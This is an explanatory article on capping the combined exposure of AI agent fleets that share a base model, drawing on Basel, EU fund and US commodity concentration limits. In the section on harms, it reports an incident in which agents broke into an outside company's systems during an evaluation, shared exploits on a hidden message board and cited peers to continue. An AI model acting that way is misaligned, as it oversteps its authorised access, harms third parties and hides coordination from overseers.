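# Aggregate exposure limits for fleets of AI agents that share one base model

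## Why many agents on one model can fail as one

An AI agent is a running copy of a trained model, called the base model, with instructions and tools that let it take actions such as payments, trades or code changes. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a company that has one agent can soon have a thousand. Agents that share a base model and count together for a limit form a fleet, whether one firm owns them or several do. An aggregate exposure limit, or fleet limit, caps the total that the fleet can lose, damage or move.

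Exposure means the most that an agent or a fleet could lose, damage or move if it acted wrongly, before any recovery. It does not depend on how likely the error is. An agent that may pay out $5,000 a day has an exposure of $5,000 a day even if it has never made a mistake. The idea of capping total exposure comes from finance, where banks and funds work under limits on what they can lose to any one borrower or issuer.

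### A thousand payment agents

A hypothetical company has a thousand agents that pay its suppliers. Each agent makes one payment a day, of at most $5,000, without human review. One day, the suppliers' accounting software switches to a new invoice format that prints the year's total billing where the old format had the balance due. The agents' shared base model misreads the new layout the same way every time, so each agent pays $4,000 too much. Every payment is under $5,000, so every agent passes its check and the company loses $4 million in total.

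A shared fault is a single cause that makes many agents err together. Papers usually call it a common shock. A bad model update or a false news story could have this effect. The $5,000 payment limit worked as its author intended, but nobody at the company decided to accept an exposure of $5 million a day. That exposure resulted from multiplying the limit, which one person chose, by the number of agents, which other people kept raising.

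Suppose the company could bear a loss of $500,000. It could limit its losses to that amount by cutting each agent's limit to $500, but then most ordinary invoices would need a human. A fleet limit still allows $5,000 payments but caps the total of unverified payments across all agents at $500,000. Once the agents reach that total, the next payment waits until someone has confirmed some of the earlier ones. The drawback is that correct payments will also wait on a busy day.

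Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem. In one version of the company, the agents' mistakes are unrelated, and each of the thousand agents overpays by $4,000 on one day in a hundred. In another, they overpay by the same amount and just as often, but all on the same days. In both versions, an auditor examining any single agent would find an overpayment on one day in a hundred and an average loss of $40 a day. The fleet's average loss is also the same, at $40,000 a day. But losing $500,000 in a day would take 125 agents overpaying at once, which will practically never happen in the first version. In the second, the company loses $4 million in a day between three and four times a year on average.

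A second agent that approves the first one's payments adds little protection if both run on the same base model, because it will probably misread the same invoices. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues more generally that agreement between agents is weak evidence when they are in effect one agent under different labels. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives an AI access to email, procurement and payment systems can put controls it used to keep separate under one identity.

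By 2021 researchers were already writing about failures caused by shared algorithms, under the name "algorithmic monoculture". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies this concern to AI agents. Few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones. Those agents will then share failure modes, security holes and biases, and overlap in training data may make even different models fail alike. The report adds that safety problems that are tolerable in one agent can compound across many, in ways that inspecting a single agent would not reveal. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* likewise warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The argument about shared models is based on the structure of the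 industry, not on measurements of how often agents fail together.

Agents can also fail together because an error passes from one to the next through messages or shared files, but the payment agents never communicated with each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson likewise distinguishes bad behaviour that spreads among agents from bad behaviour triggered in all of them by some feature of a shared environment, such as the single code repository in which all of a laboratory's agents work. Cutting the links between agents stops an error from spreading but does not prevent a failure caused by an invoice that each agent reads separately.

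### The variance of a fleet's average

A short calculation shows how much a shared fault reduces the safety that people expect from using many agents. Variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, is the usual measure of how widely the quantity varies. Let s² be the variance of one agent's error, N the number of agents, and r the correlation between two agents' errors, which runs from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when they always coincide. For simplicity, assume that every agent has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation.

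Now split each agent's error into a part that all the agents share and a part of its own, as *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* does for agents on one base model (*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, 2026). The shared part has variance r·s² and the agent's own part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging over N agents makes the separate parts cancel against each other, which divides their variance by N. The shared part is the same number for every agent, so averaging leaves it as it was. Adding the two gives

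Variance of the average = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows. The second does not contain N at all.

| Agents (N) | Error correlation (r) | Separate part | Shared part | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 s² | 0 | 0.1 s² |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 s² | 0 | 0.001 s² |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 s² | 0.5 s² | 0.55 s² |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 s² | 0.5 s² | 0.5005 s² |

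If the agents' errors are unrelated, growing the fleet from ten agents to a thousand cuts the variance of their average error by a factor of a hundred. The same growth cuts it by only about 9% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and adding more agents will never bring it below half the variance of a single agent's error.

A fleet limit applies to the total loss, which is N times the average. For the payment agents, the standard deviation of one agent's daily loss is about $398. With a thousand agents and unrelated errors, the standard deviation of the fleet's total is about $12,600. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about $282,000, or 22 times as much, even though each agent is just as reliable.

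The same result can be put as a head count. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the fleet's average does. The average of n independent agents has variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the fleet's variance, which is the same as (s²/N)(1 + (N − 1)r), and solving for n gives

Effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into 1/(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r). As N grows, 1/N goes to zero and the expression approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 and a thousand count as just under 2. At 0.1, no fleet counts as more than 10.

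The formula comes from survey research, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits it to Kish (1965) and applies it to copies of small open models that estimate quantities. With a correlation of about 0.91, thirty copies carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The experiment also helps to explain this correlation. The copies answered separately, but their answers scattered around the same wrong value. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the remaining errors of its copies were almost unrelated.

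So the correlation r depends on both the model and the work its agents do. A thousand agents doing different jobs may show little correlation in their failures for months, then fail together when they all receive invoices in the same format.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives one reason to be careful with the effective number. It applies the same formula to groups of AI models that judge other models' answers, and warns that the formula does not predict how accurate a group's majority vote will be. The paper found that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average correlation. When mistakes were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions got worse.

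The main danger for exposure is a rare fault that affects every agent at once. Suppose each payment agent errs on its own on one day in a hundred, and a shared fault makes all thousand err once in 10,000 days. The correlation is about 0.01 and the effective number is about 93, which suggests that the risk is well spread. But the company still loses $4 million on the day of the shared fault, so dividing a fleet's exposure by its effective number does not give the most it can lose.

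Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the argument from variance to large losses. They simulated customer-service agents that can move money and calculated the reserve per agent needed to cover losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents, the figure fell to $153 per agent when failures were unrelated, but only to $782 when the agents shared one model. For the whole fleet, that is about $200,000 instead of $39,000. The inputs were chosen for illustration, so the dollar amounts don't describe any real deployment. Nagaraj and Lee also prove, for a simple model in which one shock can hit every agent at once, that the average loss per agent in the worst cases settles above the ordinary expected loss as the fleet grows.

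### Three kinds of harm

In the invoice case, the deployer (the firm that runs the agents) loses the $4 million itself. This is the easiest kind of harm to limit, because the firm knows what its agents may spend and has a strong incentive to prevent the loss.

Agents can harm third parties, who never chose to run them. If the payment agents misread the bank details instead of the amount, suppliers go unpaid, and a small one may miss its payroll. Anderson describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared exploits on a hidden message board, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, so the incident reflects both influence between agents and any weaknesses they shared. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test. The incident is still a clear case of a group of agents harming an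 outsider, and a cap on the deployer's own losses would not have included that harm.

The remaining kind is disturbance of a market or an institution. For example, agents at fifty firms might read the same false news story and sell the same bond within a minute. Each sale could be lawful and within its firm's limits, and some sellers might even profit. But together the sales would lower the bond's price, which would hurt other bondholders, including those who use no agents. Nagaraj and Lee build their whole account around this step from the risk one firm takes by relying on a model to the risk many firms create together.

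These harms cannot be added into one number. A firm can count its own losses in dollars, but harm to outsiders may consist of exposed customer records or broken software, and pressure on a market is better expressed as a share of trading volume. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed records into dollars. If they are right, a fleet needs a separate cap for each kind of harm. They also point out that a reserve cannot remedy an irreversible action, one whose harm cannot be undone once it is complete. For example, a reserve can cover a financial loss but cannot make leaked data secret again.

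### Who could set a fleet limit

The deployer is the obvious candidate to enforce an aggregate limit, because it grants the permissions and can refuse the next payment. In the invoice case it could enforce the limit alone, since it owns all the agents and bears the loss. But it cannot see what other firms' agents are doing, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply.

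A model provider, the company that supplies the base model, is better placed to see activity across firms because it may serve thousands of deployers at once. It also decides when to release updates, which could introduce a shared fault. But a provider that sees a request to call a payment tool may not know whether the payment is for $50 or $50,000, or whether a bank can reverse it. It also can't see how a model is used when others download the weights and run it on their own machines.

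An insurer could cap its total payout for claims traced to one base model. Deployers would bear any losses above the cap, which would give them a reason to limit those losses, though the cap itself would not stop agents from making payments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists insurance, liability rules and procurement standards as ways to encourage responsible behaviour.

A regulator could bind every firm in a market, and it is the only one of the four whose job includes preventing harm to the market itself. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about such risks, because each bears the full cost of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone else. They add that nobody may be liable for a harm that neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected. To set a limit across firms, a regulator would first need to know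 which agents run on which model, so the Cooperative AI Foundation asks in its memo for standard agent identifiers and registries of models.

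## What concentration limits in finance already do

Financial regulators have limited combined exposures for decades, and designers of fleet limits can borrow much of their work. Three rules worth studying in detail are the Basel standard on banks' large exposures, the European Union's 5/10/40 rule for retail funds, and the US limits on positions in commodity markets.

| | Basel large exposures | EU 5/10/40 rule | US position limits |
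|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Banks | Retail investment funds | Traders in commodity derivatives |
| What counts | What the bank could lose on a counterparty | Securities from one issuer | Net position in a commodity's contracts |
| Who belongs together | Parties linked by control or economic dependence | Companies that share consolidated accounts | Accounts linked by ownership, control or an identical strategy |
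| Cap | 25% of Tier 1 capital | 5% or 10% of the fund's assets, and 40% for all large holdings together | A fixed number of contracts |
| After a breach | Tell the supervisor at once and correct it rapidly | Make correcting it a priority when selling | A violation, with short grace periods in a few cases |

### How banks limit exposure to one group

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* is a standard for all internationally active banks, which member countries apply through their own law. It limits what a bank can lose if one counterparty suddenly fails. A counterparty is anyone who owes or may come to owe the bank money, such as a borrower or a bond issuer. Banks must also hold capital in proportion to their risks, but the formulas for that requirement assume an endless number of tiny loans, so a bank could meet the requirement and still collapse because of one large borrower.

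The bank counts almost everything it could lose on the counterparty, including loans, bonds, shares, derivatives and part of the credit it has promised but not yet paid out. It must assume it would recover nothing on bonds and shares held for trading. The counterparty's chance of failing does not affect the total, so a loan to a safe borrower uses as much of the limit as the same loan to a shaky one. Guarantees and some collateral lower the exposure, but the bank must then record a new exposure to whoever provided the protection. Government debt and debts between banks within a single day are exempt.

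A bank's total exposure to one group may never exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits that can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating. The cap is 15% for one global systemically important bank's exposure to another, because the failure of one could bring down others. Banks must report every exposure of 10% or more of Tier 1 capital, and their 20 largest exposures whatever the size. A bank that breaches the cap must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

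The standard treats several counterparties as one "group of connected counterparties" if the failure of one would very likely mean the failure of all. Either of two tests can establish the connection.

Under the control test, a company that owns more than half of another's voting rights automatically controls it. A right to appoint most of the other company's board, or a contract that gives a controlling influence over its management, can also count as control.

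The test of economic dependence needs no ownership at all. It is met if trouble with funding or repayment at one company would probably cause the same trouble at another. The bank must consider, among other signs, whether:

- one company gets at least half of its yearly receipts from the other, or spends at least half of its outlays there;
- one has guaranteed so much of the other's debt that a claim would probably bankrupt it;
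- one sells much of its output to the other and could not easily find new customers;
- both would repay their loans from the same source of money, and neither has another;
- both get most of their funding from one provider that they could not replace.

Banks need to look for economic dependence only where their exposure to a counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital, because fully investigating every small borrower would cost too much. These tests leave room for judgement. In a paper on supervising the standard, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that finding a connection does not always lead to adding the exposures together.

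### Two borrowers that count as one

Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of $10 billion. Its cap for one group is $2.5 billion. It must report exposures of $1 billion or more, and it must check for economic dependence between counterparties when an exposure exceeds $500 million. The bank has lent $1.6 billion (16% of Tier 1 capital) to a carmaker and $1.1 billion (11%) to a company that makes car seats. Neither company owns any part of the other. Both loans are large enough to report and well under the cap.

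But the seat maker gets 70% of its revenue from the carmaker. If the carmaker ran out of money, the seat maker would probably miss its own loan payments. The bank must therefore treat the two as a single counterparty with an exposure of $2.7 billion, or 27% of Tier 1 capital, which is $200 million over the cap. One-way dependence is enough to connect them, even though the carmaker could buy its seats elsewhere.

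The bank could sell $200 million of the loans. It could instead buy a guarantee for $300 million of the seat maker's debt, which would lower the group's exposure to $2.4 billion and add a $300 million exposure to the guarantor. This would not help if the guarantor also depended on the carmaker, since the bank would have to count the $300 million as part of the group's exposure again. Or the bank could show its supervisor that the seat maker would find other customers in time. The two loans would then count separately again.

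The bank either adds the two exposures in full or does not add them at all. Even if it believes that the seat maker has a 40% chance of surviving the carmaker's failure, it cannot reduce the total to reflect that.

### Shared managers and unknown assets

The Basel standard's closest parallel to a shared base model is its treatment of investment funds. Suppose the same bank puts $400 million into each of seven funds managed by one firm. The funds hold unrelated assets, so a fall in one asset need not affect the others, but fraud at the firm could damage all seven. When the manager is a source of risk in this way, the bank must add the investments together, and the $2.8 billion total exceeds the cap. The bank may count them separately if, for example, the law requires a different company to hold the funds' assets. Thousands of agents doing unrelated jobs on one base model similarly share a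 point of failure.

If an investment structure depends on several outside parties, such as a manager and a firm that provides credit protection, the bank must assign its whole investment to each of them. By the same logic, an agent that relies on a base model and an outside data feed would count in full towards the limits for both.

The standard also covers cases where a bank cannot identify what a fund or similar structure holds. If the bank has invested more than 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital there, it must assign the investment to an "unknown client". It treats all such investments as claims on a single counterparty, and the 25% cap applies to their total. This gives the bank a reason to find out what it owns. A company that buys agents from vendors who will not name the base model could apply the same rule.

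### The EU's 5/10/40 rule

The EU's *Directive 2009/65/EC* (2009) covers UCITS, a type of investment fund that managers can sell to the public throughout the EU. Its *Article 52*, as published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, starts by barring a fund from putting more than 5% of its assets into securities from one issuer. Member states may raise this limit to 10%, but then holdings that each exceed 5% may together make up no more than 40% of the fund.

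A fund of €100 million that uses the higher limit could put €10 million into each of four issuers, which reaches the 40% limit. It would have to split the other €60 million into holdings of at most €5 million, which requires at least twelve more issuers. The fund therefore needs at least sixteen issuers in total, compared with ten if there were no 40% limit.

The Basel standard has no counterpart to the 40% limit. It caps each group separately, so a bank may have several groups at 25% of its capital, and four of them failing together could wipe out that capital. The EU rule combines a cap on each item with a cap on the total of the large ones. A company does something similar when it limits both the size of each agent's payment and the fleet's total.

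Issuers in the same group for consolidated accounts count as one body, although member states may allow a fund to hold up to 20% in such a group. There is no test of economic dependence, so the carmaker and the seat maker would count as two issuers. The rule is easy to apply because anyone can look up a company's accounts, but it misses links that do not involve ownership. The directive also sets higher limits of up to 35% for government bonds and up to 25% for covered bonds, which are backed by a pool of assets.

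A fund can break these limits without buying anything. If it has 9.8% of its assets in one company and that company's shares jump, the holding may rise above 10% overnight. Under Article 57 of the directive, a fund that exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control must prioritize correcting the excess when it sells assets, but it must also take its investors' interests into account, so it doesn't have to sell immediately at a bad price.

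### US position limits

US position limits protect a market, not the firm that takes the risk. They are meant to stop any one trader from building a position large enough to distort the price of a commodity such as wheat or natural gas. The current rules, *Limits on Positions* in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), forbid anyone to hold or control more than a set net position, whether it gains from rising or falling prices. Traders must convert options and equivalent swaps into futures contracts before adding them up. Positions that hedge a real business risk, such as a miller's need to buy wheat, can be exempt.

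The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets the cap as a number of contracts, regardless of the trader's wealth. It bases the cap on the market, and exchanges must give it estimates of how much of a commodity sellers could deliver, on request. Exceeding the cap is a violation, but the rules allow some time in special cases. For example, if a price change makes a trader's existing options count for more and pushes the trader over the cap, the trader has one business day to reduce the excess. A company whose hedging needs suddenly grow can apply for an exemption up to five business days after exceeding the cap.

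Traders could avoid such a limit by splitting a position across several accounts, so section 150.4 of the rules sets out which accounts count together. A person must add up the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they own 10% or more. Two people who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one person.

#### Accounts with the same strategy

Anyone who holds or controls more than one account or fund with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add the positions together, whatever share of each account they own. The exemptions from aggregation do not apply. The CFTC first adopted this provision in 2011 to stop traders from building a huge position in one commodity by spreading it over several funds that all bought the same thing. It gave index funds, which mechanically follow a published index, as an example of funds with identical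 strategies.

When the CFTC adopted the provision again in 2016, asset managers objected that it would apply to people who posed no danger. They argued that someone with $10,000 in two commodity index funds of $1 billion each might have to count both funds' positions and set up a compliance programme that cost many times the investment. The text of the rule greatly weakens this example, because it requires investors to count only their proportional share. An investor with $10,000 in a $1 billion fund owns one hundred-thousandth of it. If the fund held 20,000 contracts, the investor would count a fifth of one contract.

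The industry had more success with a different complaint. Two trade associations pointed out that nobody had defined "substantially identical" or said how to measure it, so firms could not tell whether they were complying, according to the CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017). The CFTC's staff responded that they would not recommend enforcement unless someone was using identical strategies to evade the limits. They meant this relief to last two years but have kept extending it, as in the CFTC's *Release Number 8570-22* (2022). Trade associations asked for another extension in June 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*. The resulting letter has no fixed end date, and the relief will last until a new rule on the subject takes effect, according to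 Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). The provision was still in the code in August 2026, but it has little practical force for most traders.

This provision is relevant to AI agents because it comes closer than anything else in the three rules to grouping by behaviour. It failed in practice because it had no usable test of similarity. Running on the same base model is a much clearer criterion, because a vendor can confirm it as a fact, but it does not establish how similarly two agents will act.

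The provision would also do little about agents at different firms, because it applies only where one person holds or controls several accounts. If agents at fifty unconnected firms sell the same contract after reading the same false story, no one person holds or controls all the accounts and the firms have no agreement with each other, so each firm would still have its own limit.

#### Independent account controllers

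The exemption for independent account controllers covers the opposite case, where accounts share an owner or client relationship but different people make the trading decisions. A bank or fund operator that authorises several outside advisers to trade for its clients does not have to add their positions to its own if each adviser takes no day-to-day direction from it, trades independently and does not know the other advisers' trading decisions. Each adviser must still keep its own total within the limit. The exemption does not apply to physically delivered contracts in the final period before delivery.

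The conditions are stricter if the adviser is an affiliate of the bank or of another adviser. The affiliates must have written procedures that keep each from learning about the other's trades, use trading systems that they developed separately, and work in separate places. For a similar condition elsewhere in the rules, the CFTC said that locked doors with restricted access would generally be enough, but separate desks would not.

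The CFTC's reason for this last kind of condition applies directly to shared models. It warned that a common trading system can undermine two firms' independence even if they share no information about their trades, because the system may apply the same strategy for both. It defined a trading system as a process for deciding when to trade and in which direction. This excludes software that only carries out orders, so two affiliates may share an order platform if neither can see the other's trades. Under this definition, a base model that decides what to buy looks like part of a trading system, but a payment network that executes the decision does not.

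But the CFTC allowed affiliates to use the same off-the-shelf software, provided they could not use it to coordinate indirectly. A commenter had warned that algorithms from an outside supplier could in effect coordinate firms without anyone intending it. Another group wanted exchanges to search their data for correlated strategies, since firms might not report them. The CFTC kept its position on off-the-shelf software. Two affiliates could therefore have locked doors, separate staff and no shared information, and still make the same trade at the same moment because they bought access to the same base model. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover them.

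### What carries over to a fleet of agents

Grouping is the part of these limits that applies best to AI agents. The Basel tests depend on whether parties would fail together, even if they do not communicate or have a common owner. By that standard, the payment agents that misread the same invoice format would form one group. Connected borrowers very likely fail together whatever the cause, but agents on one base model may do so only on certain inputs, so adding their exposures in full will sometimes overstate what they could lose. The Basel rule allows the same kind of overstatement for the sake of simplicity.

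A fixed cap also carries over to agents, and unlike more elaborate methods, it doesn't require an estimate of how often they cause harm. Banks estimate default rates from long records of past loans. Nagaraj and Lee point out that harmful actions by agents are rare and that attackers change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide. They express the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step. With 1,000 steps, the result is about 1% if h is one in 100,000 and about 9.5% if h is one in 10,000. Telling these two rates apart would take a lot of testing, because even at the higher rate, a test of 10,000 steps would turn up no harmful action more than a third of the time.

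A reserve based on the wrong one of those rates could be nearly ten times too small. A cap on total exposure does not depend on h, just as the Basel cap does not depend on how likely a borrower is to default. Nagaraj and Lee examine which concepts of bank risk management apply to agents, but their comparison is mainly about managing models and calculating capital. It omits the large exposures limit, and their doubts about default data are not an argument against that limit.

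Early reporting is easy to copy. Banks report an exposure to their supervisor once it reaches 10% of Tier 1 capital, two fifths of the 25% cap. At the same ratio, the company with a fleet limit of $500,000 would alert a manager once its agents had made $200,000 of unverified payments. Some US exchanges use a softer version called position accountability. A trader who passes the accountability level must provide information about the position and stop increasing it or reduce it if the exchange asks.

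The rule on breaches needs more change to work for fleets. The Basel standard requires a breach to be "rapidly rectified", which makes sense for a bank that has weeks to sell a loan. A fleet can go from half its limit to several times the limit in seconds, and it may be impossible to reverse the payments. The standard also leaves out debts between banks that last less than a day, but payment agents would do most of their damage within that time. A fleet limit therefore has to block any action that would exceed it, as brokers' controls on orders do.

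The 25% figure should not be copied either, because the Basel Committee chose it so that a bank would survive the loss. A company with $40 million in equity would survive losing $10 million to a misread invoice format, but its owners would be unlikely to accept that loss. The limit also doesn't have to be based on capital. The EU rule uses a fund's assets, and the US rule uses a number of contracts. Capital or a dedicated reserve is a sensible base for limiting a firm's own losses. Market size is a better base for limiting pressure on a market, because fifty well-capitalised firms can still push down a price. Harm to third parties has no obvious denominator, so a firm may have to cap it as a plain count, such as the number of customer records its agents can open in a day.

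### Do agents have an equivalent of capital?

Nagaraj and Lee make a more basic objection to borrowing from bank regulation. They argue that nothing does for agents what capital does for a bank. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whichever loan the loss comes from. In the mathematics of risk this property is called translation invariance. If ρ(X) is the capital that a position X requires, then adding an amount of cash m gives

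ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

so the requirement falls by exactly the cash added.

A firm protects itself against its agents with human review, narrow permissions, the ability to reverse actions, rate limits and kill switches, which Nagaraj and Lee call containment. Unlike dollars of capital, these controls are not interchangeable, since an extra reviewer does not make payments reversible. Controls also remove an uncertain share of a loss, whereas capital absorbs a definite amount. Nagaraj and Lee write the severity of a harmful action as its size times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected.

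Suppose a firm detects 80% of errors in time and can repair half of those. Then ψ is 0.4, and a $1 million error costs $600,000 on average, though any single error costs either nothing or the full million. Capital of $400,000 would leave the same $600,000 uncovered every time. The controls may also be weakest when the firm most needs them. For example, an attacker who disables the logs before stealing money both lowers ψ and raises the amount at stake.

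The paper combines this with two other differences between agents and loans, which are that agents' harms have no common unit and that some are irreversible. It concludes that one number cannot express the risk of an agent. The right answer would be a list of every combination of controls that makes the agent acceptable. Nagaraj and Lee prove that for irreversible harm, no budget for detection and reversal is large enough and only prevention works, such as removing the agent's ability to take the action. The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. This is true of review after the fact, but a firm that holds each large payment until a person approves it can stop the payment, so the result does not apply there.

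The argument is convincing for leaked data or destroyed records but much weaker for money. Nagaraj and Lee include an irrevocable payment to an outsider among the harms that a reserve cannot undo. But a bank does not get a defaulted loan back either. Its capital allows it to bear the loss and stay in business. A company with a $4 million reserve could likewise survive $4 million of overpayments that it never recovers. Capital helps only when money can make up for the loss, which can be true even if nobody can reverse the action that caused it.

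Their own paper supports this reply, since it accepts that capital can offset a monetary loss. Its running example, an agent that handles customer sessions, measures financial loss in dollars, separately from exposed data and compliance breaches. A firm can also buy insurance so that the insurer's capital absorbs part of the loss. Either way, the money has to cover what the whole fleet could lose at once from a shared fault.

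A firm can cap its agents' potential monetary losses much as a bank caps its loans, based on how much it can afford to lose. For stolen customer records, it can still group the agents and add up how many records they could expose, but the cap has to be low enough that the firm could accept a leak of that size.

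## Deciding which agents count together and what they can do

A firm can add up its agents' exposures only if it knows which agents it has, what they share and what each of them could do. Firms usually keep this information in a register with an entry for each agent. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of what companies need to understand their agents, found near-universal agreement among practitioners that such a register has to come first. The practitioners wanted it to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. For a fleet limit, the register must also show what the agents have in common.

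### The agent register

The table shows what an entry might contain for one of the thousand payment agents in the invoice example.

| Entry | Payment agent | Why it matters for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.1 | A bad update affects every agent on that version |
| Prompt template | Supplier payments, version 12 | A mistake in shared instructions affects every agent that follows them |
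| Tools | Invoice reader, bank connection | A faulty tool can mislead agents on any model |
| Data sources | Supplier database | A false record can do the same |
| Credentials | Accounts-payable clerk's login | A stolen login gives a thief everything it opens |
| Steps between human checks | 15 per payment, with no check before the money leaves | An error can continue until someone looks |
| Reach of permissions | One payment a day of up to $5,000 | Sets the exposure |

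Nagaraj and Lee would also list base models, prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search as separate items. Each would have a version number and an independent review, because a change to one of them affects every agent that uses it. They point out that two agents with the same permissions are safer together if they run on different base models, which a firm would miss if it assessed each agent separately.

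The register needs to record which version of each item was used for every payment, as well as the current version. *Diviner* (2026) describes a similar registry for agents that diagnose faults in large computer systems, which records the exact version of each tool and workflow used in an investigation. Suppose the company moves its agents to a new model version over a week and finds out on Friday that this version misreads invoices. If the register shows only the current version, the company cannot tell which of the week's payments to check.

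Existing agent registries often hold less information than this, since many serve mainly to help people and software find an agent. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), the earliest were simple files that typically gave an agent's name, network address and basic capabilities. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes that registries also record what an agent depends on, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components.

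Banks already keep inventories of the statistical models they use. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, replaced the 2011 version on which Nagaraj and Lee build their framework. It recommends an inventory detailed enough to manage risk both model by model and in aggregate, and it lists reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as a source of aggregate risk. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them, so a bank that wants a register of agents has to design its own.

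### Which agents to count together

The Basel standard counts borrowers together if the failure of one would very likely mean the failure of the others. To apply this to agents, a firm has to decide which shared items in the register are enough to connect them. If the groups are too narrow, agents in different groups may fail together and lose more than the firm meant to allow. Groups that are too broad will delay correct work by counting together agents that would never have failed at the same time.

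The narrowest option is to count together only agents on the same version of a model. That covers a bad update, but successive versions may share a flaw, such as misreading the same invoices. If each version has its own limit of $500,000, a company that moves half of its payment agents to a new version raises the total they can make in unverified payments to $1 million. The company should record each agent's version, but upgraded agents should still count toward the same limit.

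Counting a whole model family together, such as every version of Claude, closes the loophole, but it will overstate the exposure if a small and a large model in the family make different mistakes. The groups can also become very large. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that buys agents from ten vendors may therefore have only three groups. Staufer warns in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that an outage or a safety regression in one model could cascade across hundreds of agents. The index shows that the agents share models, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together.

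Fine-tuned descendants, which companies make by training an existing model further, are harder to group. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, a programming model from Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trained the model on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on realistic programming tasks. Cursor's later Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

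A firm that counts Composer 2 separately from Kimi, the model it was built on, could miss flaws that survived the extra training. If it counts them together, it may overstate the exposure, because the extra training may have removed some flaws. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base. That figure measures how much training each company did, so it is weak evidence of which errors remain. Firms should count a descendant with its parent until tests show that the two make different errors.

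Agents on different models can also fail together if they use the same tool. If an invoice reader returns the wrong amount, an agent on Claude and an agent on GPT will both pay it. Grouping by model alone would miss this. It makes more sense to add a limit only for tools and data sources whose errors would lead directly to a harmful action than to group agents by every tool they share. Almost every agent uses email, so grouping by every shared tool would soon put the whole company in one group. A shared technical standard is not enough to connect agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, but two agents can follow the same protocol and have no tool in common.

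Some vendors do not say which model their agents run on. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi, and that an outside developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic. A company that used both Composer 2 and Kimi at the time would have had no reason to count them together.

If a vendor doesn't disclose which base model an agent runs on, treating that agent as unrelated to all others would reward the vendor for secrecy. The Basel rule for unidentified investments would put all such agents into one group, but even that can understate the exposure. Suppose a firm limits exposure to $500,000 per group and has $300,000 on Claude and $250,000 on undisclosed models. Both groups are within the limit, but if the undisclosed models are also Claude, the firm's exposure to Claude is $550,000. Counting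 the agents on undisclosed models in every known group avoids this error. It will usually overstate the exposure, which gives the firm a reason to require vendors to name the model in the contract.

Nine of the agents in the index let the user choose between model providers. An agent that can switch should count towards the limit of every model family it can switch to, unless the firm fixes the choice. HubSpot's Breeze agents select a model automatically but support only OpenAI's models, so a customer knows the family but not the version.

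### From expected harm to exposure

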